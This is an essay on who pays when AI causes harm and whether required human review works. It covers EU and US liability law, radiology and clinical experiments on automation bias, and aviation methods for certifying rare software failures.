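EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the revised Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853 into national law. It applies to products, including software such as AI systems, that reach the market after that date. An injured person must show that the product was defective, meaning it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused her injury. She doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was negligent.

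The directive does not make companies pay for every error. A system that errs in one renewal in 500 might be as safe as anyone could expect, and a patient harmed by one of those errors would then receive nothing. The company would have less reason to prevent such errors than the strictly liable company in the economic example.

The directive makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume either or both once the claimant has shown that they are likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

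The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or discrimination, so people can't use it when an AI system wrongly refuses them a loan or a welfare payment. It also doesn't usually apply to hospitals or banks that only use an AI system, so claims against them depend mainly on other national and EU laws.

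A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove fault-based claims for a wider range of harms. According to Bauer's *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), the European Commission dropped it in its work programme of 11 February 2025, and no successor is under consideration. The people most exposed to wrongful refusals therefore gained the least from the EU's reforms.

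Insurance has become less dependable too. Bauer dates a set of exclusions for generative AI to January 2026. These exclude claims connected with generative AI from policies that might otherwise have covered them. The standard wording that the data company Verisk prepared for US general liability policies is optional, and professional liability policies have their own terms, so some businesses may still be covered. But a small company whose policy contains an exclusion must pay such claims from its own assets, which may be worth far less than the harm. A law that required insurance could keep such a company out of the market until it had enough evidence to persuade an insurer to cover it.

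### The dispute over clinicians

In medicine, there is now a public debate about who should pay when AI causes harm. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. In October, groups representing healthcare professionals and organisations asked the agency to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The American Hospital Association (2025) had already asked for standards that would apply to vendors and developers for checking devices after release.

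A week after the report on that request, the American Medical Association (AMA) proposed dividing responsibility among physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy clinical AI. According to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026), the AMA objects to making physicians responsible for preventing AI from harming patients when much of the system's development and deployment is outside their control. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the proposal also targets indemnification clauses, in which one party agrees to cover the other's legal costs. Such a clause might leave a hospital paying for a fault in the vendor's software.

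Control is a good argument for holding the developer liable, because the developer can inspect the training data and test the software on thousands of patients, while a physician can't. But the developer doesn't know that a particular patient forgot to mention a new drug. A physician who had that information and ignored it made her own mistake, and holding the developer liable for it would give her less reason to be careful.

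The AMA also wants physicians to keep their authority. Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* describes an AMA policy under which clinical AI tools must work with a physician-led team and at the treating physician's direction. Bruce Scott, then the AMA's president, promised patients that "a physician will remain at the heart of their care", according to Medical Economics. At the same time, the AMA has asked the federal government to limit physicians' liability for AI errors and performance problems. Physicians could reasonably direct the use of AI without being liable for its hidden faults. An arrangement in which they must approve each output but are never liable for approving a wrong one is harder to defend, because their approval is then worth little to the patient.

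In an earlier round of comments on monitoring AI devices, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the reporting, while device companies opposed new requirements, according to MedTech Dive. The FDA can require a manufacturer to test and monitor a device, but US courts decide, mostly under state law, who compensates an injured patient. The US Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that the FDA's strictest form of approval bars many state claims over a device's safety. Most AI devices reach the market by an easier route that gives manufacturers less protection, but where the bar applies, the patient may be able to sue only the doctor or hospital.

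### How a review mandate moves liability

A law that requires a physician to approve each AI output gives her a legal duty that she can breach and gives the developer a defence. In many US states, a drug or medical device manufacturer that adequately warns the physician has usually met its duty to warn the patient. An AI developer could tell physicians to verify every recommendation, then argue that a patient's injury resulted from a physician's failure to do so. This is one way the law can create a moral crumple zone, in which the nearest person takes the blame.

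Moving liability also changes how carefully people work. In the example with a 2 percent error rate, the errors that the reviewer misses cause an average of $40 of harm per case. If she had to pay for all of that harm, her expected liability would be twice the $20 cost of the review. She would probably refuse the work, demand more money or reject many sound renewals, since patients are less likely to sue over a wrongful refusal. Negligence law would spare her from paying for errors that a careful physician would also have missed. But a court examining a single injury may find the error more obvious than it was among hundreds of correct cases.

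Human review gives the developer less reason to improve the system, even if the developer remains liable. In the model by De Chiara and colleagues, if a doctor catches 80 percent of unreliable recommendations, each improvement in reliability saves the developer 80 percent less. Some reduction in spending on reliability makes sense, because the errors she catches do no harm. But the developer can cut too much, because it ignores the cost of her checks and the other benefits she would get from a more reliable system.

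Lawmakers could instead hold the doctor liable if she doesn't check the output, and the developer liable if she does. De Chiara and colleagues find that this produces more checking than is worthwhile. If a court can confirm that the doctor checked but not what she found, and her reputation is little affected, she may check only to escape liability. In that case, she goes ahead with the treatment even if she finds that the recommendation was unreliable. A law that accepts a signature as proof of review encourages the same behaviour.

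EU product liability law avoids part of this problem. If a doctor's mistake contributes to the harm caused by a defective product, that doesn't reduce what the manufacturer (here, the AI developer) owes the injured patient, although the manufacturer may be able to recover a share from the doctor or hospital afterwards. The patient can be paid without first establishing who was more at fault, and the developer still has a reason to fix the defect.

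Bauer argues that customers must rely on contracts because they can't judge human oversight by inspecting it. A hospital that buys a service with human oversight can see that the provider has assigned and trained people, but not whether they could correct the AI when it fails. According to Bauer, a provider can certify this only by promising to pay when its oversight fails. The promise costs little if its reviewers are good and a lot if they approve decisions without checking them. Bauer runs a compliance advisory firm and has published a book that draws on this work, and the paper discloses both interests. The argument is also theoretical, and a promise to pay is worth little if the provider lacks the money or the customer can't prove the failure. Planted errors would let a customer test the oversight before anyone was hurt.

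## Do human reviewers catch the machine's errors?

A review requirement prevents harm only if reviewers notice when the AI is wrong and leave its answer alone when it is right. In most experiments on this, doctors read scans or diagnose written cases with and without an AI's answer. Many of these experiments measure whether the AI makes doctors more accurate, but a regulator deciding whether to require review needs to know whether a doctor's review makes the AI's decisions more accurate. If a doctor is right in 75 percent of cases, the AI in 90 percent and the two together in 85 percent, the doctor does better with the AI, but requiring her review lowers the accuracy of the AI's decisions from 90 to 85 percent.

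### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 radiologists to diagnose past Stanford patients from chest X-rays. They read some X-rays with no other information, some with an AI's estimate of the probability of disease, some with the patient's clinical history and some with both. The history contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had used. Most of the conditions they were looking for have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy by how closely an answer matched the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

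The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its estimates, they moved their own about 18 percent closer to the AI's and took about 4 percent longer, but on average they became no more accurate. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI lacked, brought their answers about 4 percent closer to the specialists' opinion.

That average combines gains and losses that cancel out. The AI's estimate improved diagnoses when it gave a low probability of disease and made them worse when the probability was intermediate. It also helped radiologists who were uncertain, but worsened the diagnoses of those who were already correctly confident that no disease was present.

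Agarwal and colleagues trace the losses to two errors in how radiologists combine evidence. They describe the process with the equation

log O = b·log A + d·log R

A radiologist who correctly combines her own assessment with independent evidence from an AI adds the two as log odds, giving each a weight of 1. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.88 for their own assessment and 0.26 for the AI's evidence, so they gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserved. If a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20 percent and the AI has independent evidence that should multiply the odds by nine, the correct answer is 69 percent, but with these weights she arrives at 34 percent. The researchers call this *automation neglect*, the opposite of automation bias.

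The other error is to treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence when it comes from the same X-ray. Suppose one patient in ten has a certain condition, and a radiologist who notices a faint shadow puts this patient's chance at 50 percent. The AI's estimate is 30 percent. Because that is above the usual 10 percent, she takes it as further evidence of disease and raises her estimate. But the AI's estimate already takes the shadow into account and is lower than hers, so it should probably have lowered her estimate. In more than a fifth of readings, treating the AI as independent would push a radiologist in the wrong direction, and in those readings the AI's estimate did make radiologists less accurate.

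This second error causes the harm. A radiologist who only gave the AI too little weight would still get some benefit from it, because she would adjust her assessment in the right direction, but not far enough.

The researchers then worked out who should decide each case, given the AI's estimate and a cost of $10 for a radiologist's time. For one common finding, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If it costs far more, radiologists should take part in about half of the cases, but mostly without seeing the AI's estimate. This is because the AI did better alone than with a radiologist when it was confident, and radiologists did better without the AI when it was unsure. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, they should work with the AI far more often.

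A rule that every AI output needs a physician's approval therefore requires the one arrangement that seldom performed best. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, and the physician Eric Topol have argued for giving AI and humans separate roles, according to the Radiological Society of North America's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*. In one of their proposals, an AI clears normal scans and passes the abnormal ones to a radiologist.

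The experiment has limits. The radiologists were reading old cases, so their mistakes could not harm patients. The AI was an image classifier published in 2019, and the researchers leave open whether the result applies to generative AI, which can give reasons and answer questions.

### When the advice is wrong

Experimenters can measure more directly how often reviewers catch errors by giving them wrong advice on purpose. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

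When the AI's suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80 percent of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced graded 20 percent correctly, the moderately experienced 25 percent, and the very experienced 46 percent, so even the best group missed more than half of the AI's errors.

These figures may not apply in a clinic. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that the suggestions came from a simulated system. A real product that was wrong in 30 percent of cases would soon lose its users' trust. Its mistakes might also differ from the ones the experimenters chose, and some would be easier to spot.

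A larger experiment on knee injuries had a better result. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals looked for a torn ligament in the same 200 MRI scans twice, two weeks apart, once with an AI's diagnosis and once without. They could also see the patient's medical history and how confident the AI was. The AI alone was right about 91 percent of the time.

| Clinicians | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
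|---|---|---|
| Sports medicine specialists | 96.5% | 98.2% |
| Trainees in sports medicine | 89.8% | 96.2% |
| Other orthopaedic clinicians | 79.0% | 95.5% |

All three groups did better with the AI than they or the AI did alone. When the AI was wrong, the clinicians gave the right diagnosis about 67 percent of the time, and they wrongly overruled fewer than 1 percent of its correct answers. They did slightly better than the reviewer in the break-even example, who catches 60 percent of errors and wrongly overrules 1 percent of correct decisions.

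Automation bias still did harm. The clinicians made 290 mistakes when using the AI, and in 132 of these (45.5 percent), a clinician who had been right without the AI followed its wrong advice. On scans the AI got wrong, clinicians were right 77 percent of the time without its advice, ten percentage points more than with it. In interviews afterwards, none of the clinicians thought the AI had misled them. But its advice also corrected 833 mistakes, more than six for each one it caused.

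The two experiments had different results partly because the errors were easier to spot in one than in the other. Most clinicians could diagnose the scans that the knee AI misdiagnosed, so they had a good chance of noticing when it was wrong. A reviewer is unlikely to catch an error that she would have made herself. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, that AI tools improved medical decisions in some studies but not in others.

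Experience seems to reduce the effect of the machine's errors on reviewers without eliminating it. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists read 20 brain scans, half of which included at least one false alarm from commercial AI software. The false alarms made the group as a whole more likely to suspect an aneurysm, and the inexperienced radiologists also recommended more intensive follow-up. Nine radiologists are too few to establish how much experience helps.

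Reviewers may also judge a case correctly and still follow the AI's wrong advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents saw wrong estimates of breast cancer risk. In 19.4 percent of the cases they had graded correctly, they changed the patient's management to follow the estimate. A regulator that measured only whether reviewers read the scan correctly would miss these errors.

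### Doctors using language models

Language models give advice in fluent prose and can argue for it. *Augmentation or erosion* says this could plausibly worsen automation bias, but none of the studies it covers tested that directly.

The first randomised trials mainly found that doctors gained little from using AI. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, half of the physicians with a language model and half without. Those with the model scored 76 percent for diagnostic reasoning and those without it 74 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it. Doctors who reviewed the model's answers the way these physicians used them would have lost most of that advantage.

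*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 physicians six written cases with ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. These physicians scored 73 percent, while those given error-free recommendations scored 85 percent. All of them had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output, so training of this kind doesn't reliably protect doctors from the model's errors.

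*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a newer simulation, which tested voice-based suggestions that reach the doctor while she is still asking the patient questions. It also found a sign of overreliance. The paper notes that in one later trial, GPT-4 modestly improved how physicians handled patient care, and that the benefit may be greater when doctors and AI work together in a planned way.

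*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports evidence on the other side from a trial with real patients. A chatbot interviewed patients and prepared a report before they saw a specialist. The researchers trained software to distinguish the notes of doctors who had received these reports from those of doctors who had not, and it did little better than chance. The doctors therefore showed no sign of copying the chatbot. But copying would have left few traces if the chatbot's assessments mostly agreed with the doctors' own, and the comparison can't show what the doctors would have done with a seriously wrong report.

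### Officials and discrimination

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and compared the role they give people with research on how well people can perform it. Many of the policies rely on officials to recognise and overrule bad recommendations. The experiments Green reviews suggest that people do this poorly and sometimes make outcomes less fair by selectively accepting or rejecting an algorithm's advice.

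Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan. Under this rule, Michigan's agency would have had to test whether its staff could tell fraudulent claimants from honest ones, instead of just promising that they would look at the fraud system's findings.

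Michigan's experience also suggests that Green's conclusion can be taken too far, since some of the agency's investigators probably did clear innocent people.

Discrimination is harder to catch. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair or a biased AI. The professionals were as likely to follow the biased AI as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination.

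A loan officer who reviews rejected applications one at a time is unlikely to notice that women are being turned down when men with the same income usually get the loan. A regulator that wants to prevent discrimination should therefore compare outcomes between groups, whether or not it also requires human review.

Officials don't always trust a machine more than a person, though. In three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found that participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. Some of what looks like automation bias may be a general tendency to accept advice, which could also lead reviewers to defer to a second human opinion.

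### The point at which the AI does better alone

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve results when people were more accurate than the AI and worsen them when the AI was more accurate. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, the kind that review requirements cover.

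Most of those experiments used AI that is now old, and pooling them cannot explain the pattern. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on the radiologists' second error. In its model, a person and an AI each estimate an unknown quantity, such as how far a patient's kidney function has declined, using clues that partly overlap. The person knows how reliable the AI is but treats its answer as independent of what she already knows, so she counts the shared clues twice.

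Let k be the precision of what everyone knew beforehand, h the precision of the person's information and a the precision of the AI's, where precision is the inverse of the variance of the error. Let λ be the overlap, the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The average squared error is then

1/(k + h) for the person alone,

1/(k + a) for the AI alone, and

1/T + 2λa/T² for the person with the AI, where T = k + h + a.

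The last term is the error added by the overlap, including the error from double counting. The table shows the average error when k and h are both 1 and the person already has half of the AI's clues.

| AI's precision | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 1.6 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

In the first two rows, the person and the AI do better together than either does alone. In the third, the AI still helps the person, but it would do better alone. This happens once the AI's precision exceeds about 1.41 times the person's.

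The point at which the AI does better alone than with a person depends on how many of its clues she also has. If she has only a quarter of them, that point comes when the AI's precision is about 2.6 times hers. If she has more than half, a weak AI makes her less accurate than she would be alone. If she has more than three-quarters, working together is never best, and the AI should take over as soon as it is better than she is.

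Amin and colleagues conclude that AI alone will eventually outperform people using AI if the AI keeps improving and people keep using it in the same way. But a person who accounted for the overlap correctly would never do worse than the AI alone. The AI may also stop improving before it reaches the threshold, because in the model it can use only the clues it has access to. For example, an AI with access only to prescription records will not detect that a patient looks unwell, however good it becomes.

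The radiologists also gave the AI too little weight, which the model leaves out. Reviewers who do this lose much of the benefit of a very accurate AI, so in practice the AI may do better alone sooner than these figures suggest.

### Loss of skill

Reviewers may catch fewer errors after years of working with AI because they no longer practise the task. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4 percent in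 the three months after.

All 19 doctors were experienced, so a fall of a fifth within months is alarming if the AI caused it. But the study was observational and did not randomly assign patients to the two periods it compared. In the later period, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used the AI. Examinations with the AI found adenomas in about 25 percent of patients, which is also below the earlier rate. Something else may therefore have changed, such as the mix of patients or the number of examinations per doctor.

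The study is still a reason to test reviewers regularly without the AI. If a hospital relies on its doctors to catch the AI's errors and to take over when the AI fails, it needs to know whether they can still do the work.

### What makes reviewers better

The simplest remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who began with a provisional answer agreed with the AI less often and took no longer. But they agreed with it less whether it was right or wrong, so the practice did not make them better at telling good advice from bad.

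In the chest X-ray experiment, too, a first judgement was probably not enough to prevent the two belief errors. In one of its designs, 35 radiologists diagnosed 50 patients alone and then again with the AI, and the researchers' estimates of those errors draw partly on these readings. First judgements are still useful in enforcement, because a regulator can compare them with the final answers to see how often reviewers changed a correct answer to match the AI's. The regulator can also ask reviewers why they changed their answers. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents who regraded mammograms after seeing an AI's output gave mixed reasons. Sometimes the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, and sometimes they trusted it more than themselves.

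Planted errors address a different problem, which is that people overlook things they seldom see. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images resembling airport X-rays. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when one image in 100 did. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) later found that short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback restored much of the lost performance. Falling effort can partly explain why reviewers miss rare errors, but these volunteers were searching every image, so paying reviewers more may not be enough.

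An older experiment supports both planting errors for reviewers to find and lightening their workloads. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers fly a simulated aircraft while an automated system watched for engine faults. When the system's reliability stayed the same, the volunteers became much worse at noticing its failures within about 20 minutes. They did far better when its reliability kept changing. When monitoring was their only task, they caught failures efficiently in either case. A physician who approves renewals between appointments also has to divide her attention, and her employer could help her catch more errors by giving her a separate hour for renewals.

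Reviewers also check more when checking is easy. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, gave people mazes with an AI's suggested way out. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made a difficult maze much quicker to check, but had little effect otherwise. This fits the finding summarised in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to corroborate. For a prescription renewal, a link to the latest kidney test would probably help the physician more than a paragraph explaining why the AI rated the drug safe.

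Explanations of an AI's predictions do little to protect against its errors if they don't make the predictions easier to check. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, an experiment led by Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan found that a biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy by more than 11 percentage points. When clinicians also saw an explanation of the AI's predictions, their accuracy still fell by about nine points.

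Warnings may not work much better. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research in which clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after being told that the system was unreliable. The EU AI Act still relies partly on awareness, as it requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that this puts the duty on the provider, although the deployer controls some of the causes, such as how the work is organised.

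Software can also withhold advice that is likely to mislead. In the knee experiment, clinicians did worse with the AI than without it when its output fell in an uncertain middle range. The researchers estimated from the clinicians' existing answers that hiding the AI's diagnosis in the range where it was more likely to mislead than to correct would have reduced automation bias by 41.7 percent. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues propose a related method in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (2026). They found that using a second model to decide which predictions to withhold can improve the joint performance of people and AI. They are particularly concerned with patient groups for whom the first model is less accurate.

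### When review adds accuracy

Reviewers have the best chance of improving on an AI when they have information it lacks. Only extra information made the radiologists more accurate on average. A physician reviewing a prescription renewal can get such information by calling the patient or ordering a kidney test when the interview leaves doubt.

A reviewer should also be careful about when to overrule the machine. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider two decision-makers whose probabilities are calibrated, meaning that, for example, 70 percent of the cases each calls 70 percent likely turn out to be true. They prove that any fixed rule for combining the two probabilities can do worse than the less accurate decision-maker, unless it essentially always follows the same one. This applies to averaging the probabilities and to trusting whoever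 is more confident.

A reviewer's confidence is less reliable when the AI disagrees with her. Suppose a physician is 95 percent sure of her judgment in each of 1,000 cases and is right in 950. The AI disagrees with her in 60 cases, including 45 of the 50 she got wrong. She is then right in only 15 of the 60 disputed cases, or a quarter, although she feels equally sure about all of them.

The theorem allows one exception, overruling the usual decision-maker when the other is justifiably certain. A reviewer in this role would leave most of the AI's decisions alone and step in for obvious mistakes, such as recommending a drug to which the patient is known to be allergic. Peng and colleagues also note that more ambitious ways of combining the two become possible with data on which is right in which kinds of case. A staged release can provide such data if physicians record their own decisions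 before seeing the AI's and experts then establish which were right.

Better AI changes some of these conclusions more than others. The chest X-ray system dates from 2019, and the language-model trials with the clearest results used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which are now several generations old. The error rates of these systems are a poor guide to those of current ones. The human errors, such as counting shared evidence twice or missing rare cases, depend less on the model, and there is no good reason to expect them to disappear when it improves.

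Reviewers can probably add less and less accuracy on tasks where the AI has all the relevant information. On the fact-checking task described earlier, people would add almost nothing to a frontier model of mid-2026. But a better model working from the same incomplete record still lacks the kidney test result. A physician who looks for that patient's result can prevent an error that neither a more capable AI nor a second reading of the interview would reveal.

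## Can tests show that severe errors are rare enough?

Human reviewers miss many errors, which strengthens the case for relying on measured error rates. Measurement works well for errors that occur once every few hundred cases, but the most severe errors should be far rarer. Aviation regulators have spent decades working out how to show that a failure is rare enough when it may never have happened.

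### Failure targets for aircraft

In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sorts the possible failures of an airliner's systems into severity classes and sets a maximum rate for each. The last column of the table lists how long a system would have to run without such a failure to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its failure rate is no higher than the maximum, based on the 3/n bound.

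| Severity class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion |

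The rates are order-of-magnitude figures, and the FAA does not ask manufacturers to calculate one for minor failures. Each rate applies to a single type of failure, not to the whole aircraft. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the one-in-a-billion rate comes from the aim that all of an aircraft's systems together cause less than one accident in 10 million hours. If about 100 different failures could each cause a fatal accident, each can happen at most once in a billion hours.

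One aircraft flying day and night would take about 342,000 years to complete three billion hours. A thousand aircraft would need 342 years.

### Why more testing doesn't solve the problem

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) considered an even stricter target, a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this target would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing. Even if 10,000 copies were tested at once, the first failure would take about 114 years on average.

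They also asked whether testers could extrapolate from a program's improvement as programmers fix its bugs. In one experiment, a program failed on 98 percent of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target for a flight control system, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Systems that receive inputs less often are easier to test. A flight control computer processes about ten inputs a second. If a system received only one input a day, and testers could run each in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli calculate that it could meet the same target after about 16 months of testing. Many AI decisions have this advantage, because software can work through old cases much faster than new ones arrive. But those 16 months would require more than 400 million test cases, and someone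 would have to know the right answer to each.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking how much an assessor should believe after a successful test. Suppose she begins with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees the system run for T hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is

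T / (T + t)

After 10,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of lasting another 10,000 hours. Its chance of lasting another billion hours is about one in 100,000. Evidence that the developers worked carefully makes the assessor more confident, but Littlewood and Strigini found that combining it with test results still left the assessor far short of the required level.

Faster computers have since made much longer simulated tests possible. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a review of their argument, but point out that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that marks the answers is correct. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the marking program overlooks a whole class of failures, a billion more simulated hours will not remove that doubt.

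### What certification does instead

Manufacturers estimate the chance of a very rare failure from the failure rates of parts that they can test. In a *fault tree*, an engineer starts with the catastrophe and works backwards through the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. Suppose either of two computers can control an aircraft, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 10 billion. Testers can confirm each computer's rate with 300,000 failure-free hours, which a few dozen test units can complete in about a year.

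This calculation is correct only if the two computers fail independently. If one failure in 100 disables both, perhaps because they share a power supply, the aircraft will lose both about once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often as calculated. The FAA therefore expects manufacturers to look for common causes of failure, and its rules do not allow any single failure to be catastrophic. It also generally considers a calculation alone insufficient evidence that a failure is this rare.

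Two computers running the same program will make the same mistake, so separate power supplies don't protect against a software bug. A manufacturer could have several teams write different programs for the same job and use the answer most of the programs give. Butler and Finelli explain why nobody could verify the resulting failure rate. Suppose each of three programs fails once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, two will fail together about three times in 10 billion hours. But if two actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years would probably not reveal a joint failure.

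Programs written by different teams do fail on the same inputs. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The average version failed on 0.07 percent of them, and the versions' failures coincided much more often than they would have by chance.

Regulators therefore judge safety-critical software largely by how its developers built it. The main standard, DO-178C, has five levels, with stricter requirements for software whose failure would have more severe effects. Developers must meet 71 objectives if a failure could be catastrophic (Level A), compared with 26 if it would be minor (Level D). They must trace the code back to written requirements, and at Level A they must also show through tests that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

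DO-178C does not convert this work into a failure rate. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard gives no guidance on common methods of predicting software reliability because these methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Littlewood and Strigini criticised an earlier edition for requiring a very low failure probability but accepting "some other, insufficient method of certification". In their 2011 review, they complained that there was still little hard evidence of how much the recommended practices improve reliability.

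### Learned models in aircraft

Machine learning undermines even this kind of assurance. An engineer can read a conventional program and say which requirement each part serves. A learned model's behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers that a computer adjusted to fit training data, and nobody can trace any one of them to a requirement. An inspector could confirm that the software runs the model as designed and still not know how the model will respond to an unfamiliar image of a runway.

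SAE International and its European counterpart, the standards body EUROCAE, have had a joint committee on this problem since 2019. The committee's initial gap analysis, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, examines why developers cannot reliably use the existing standards for AI. The committee then drafted a new standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, which adds requirements for the training data, the learning process and the model's measured performance.

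SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, describes a cautious first version of the planned standard. It covers only models that learn from labelled examples before use and don't change afterwards. Developers could use it only for functions whose failure would be "major" at worst, a category less severe than hazardous or catastrophic. The committee had received about 1,800 comments in a first ballot, planned a second for March 2026 and aimed to publish that June, but warned that these dates could change. EUROCAE has scheduled a study of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for June 2027.

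The committee presents the limit as a precaution against uncertainty about a new technology, but the limit is also near the point where testing stops being practical. Showing a rate of one failure in 100,000 hours takes 300,000 hours of testing without a failure, which is expensive but possible, while the next class takes 100 times as many hours.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has not finished its rules either. Its first proposal, from November 2025, sets general standards for AI that assists people or works with them. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the comment period had ended in March and that the agency had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the standards to particular areas of aviation. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, said it was due in 2026,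 but it had not appeared when Ryan wrote. In June 2026 EASA also published a draft concept paper on more advanced automation, in which people may play little or no part during operation. The paper is guidance for future rules and does not yet permit such automation.

### Driverless cars

Testing can prove more when a system operates on a large scale and its failures are less rare. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers, who then caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would have needed more than 12 years to cover that distance.

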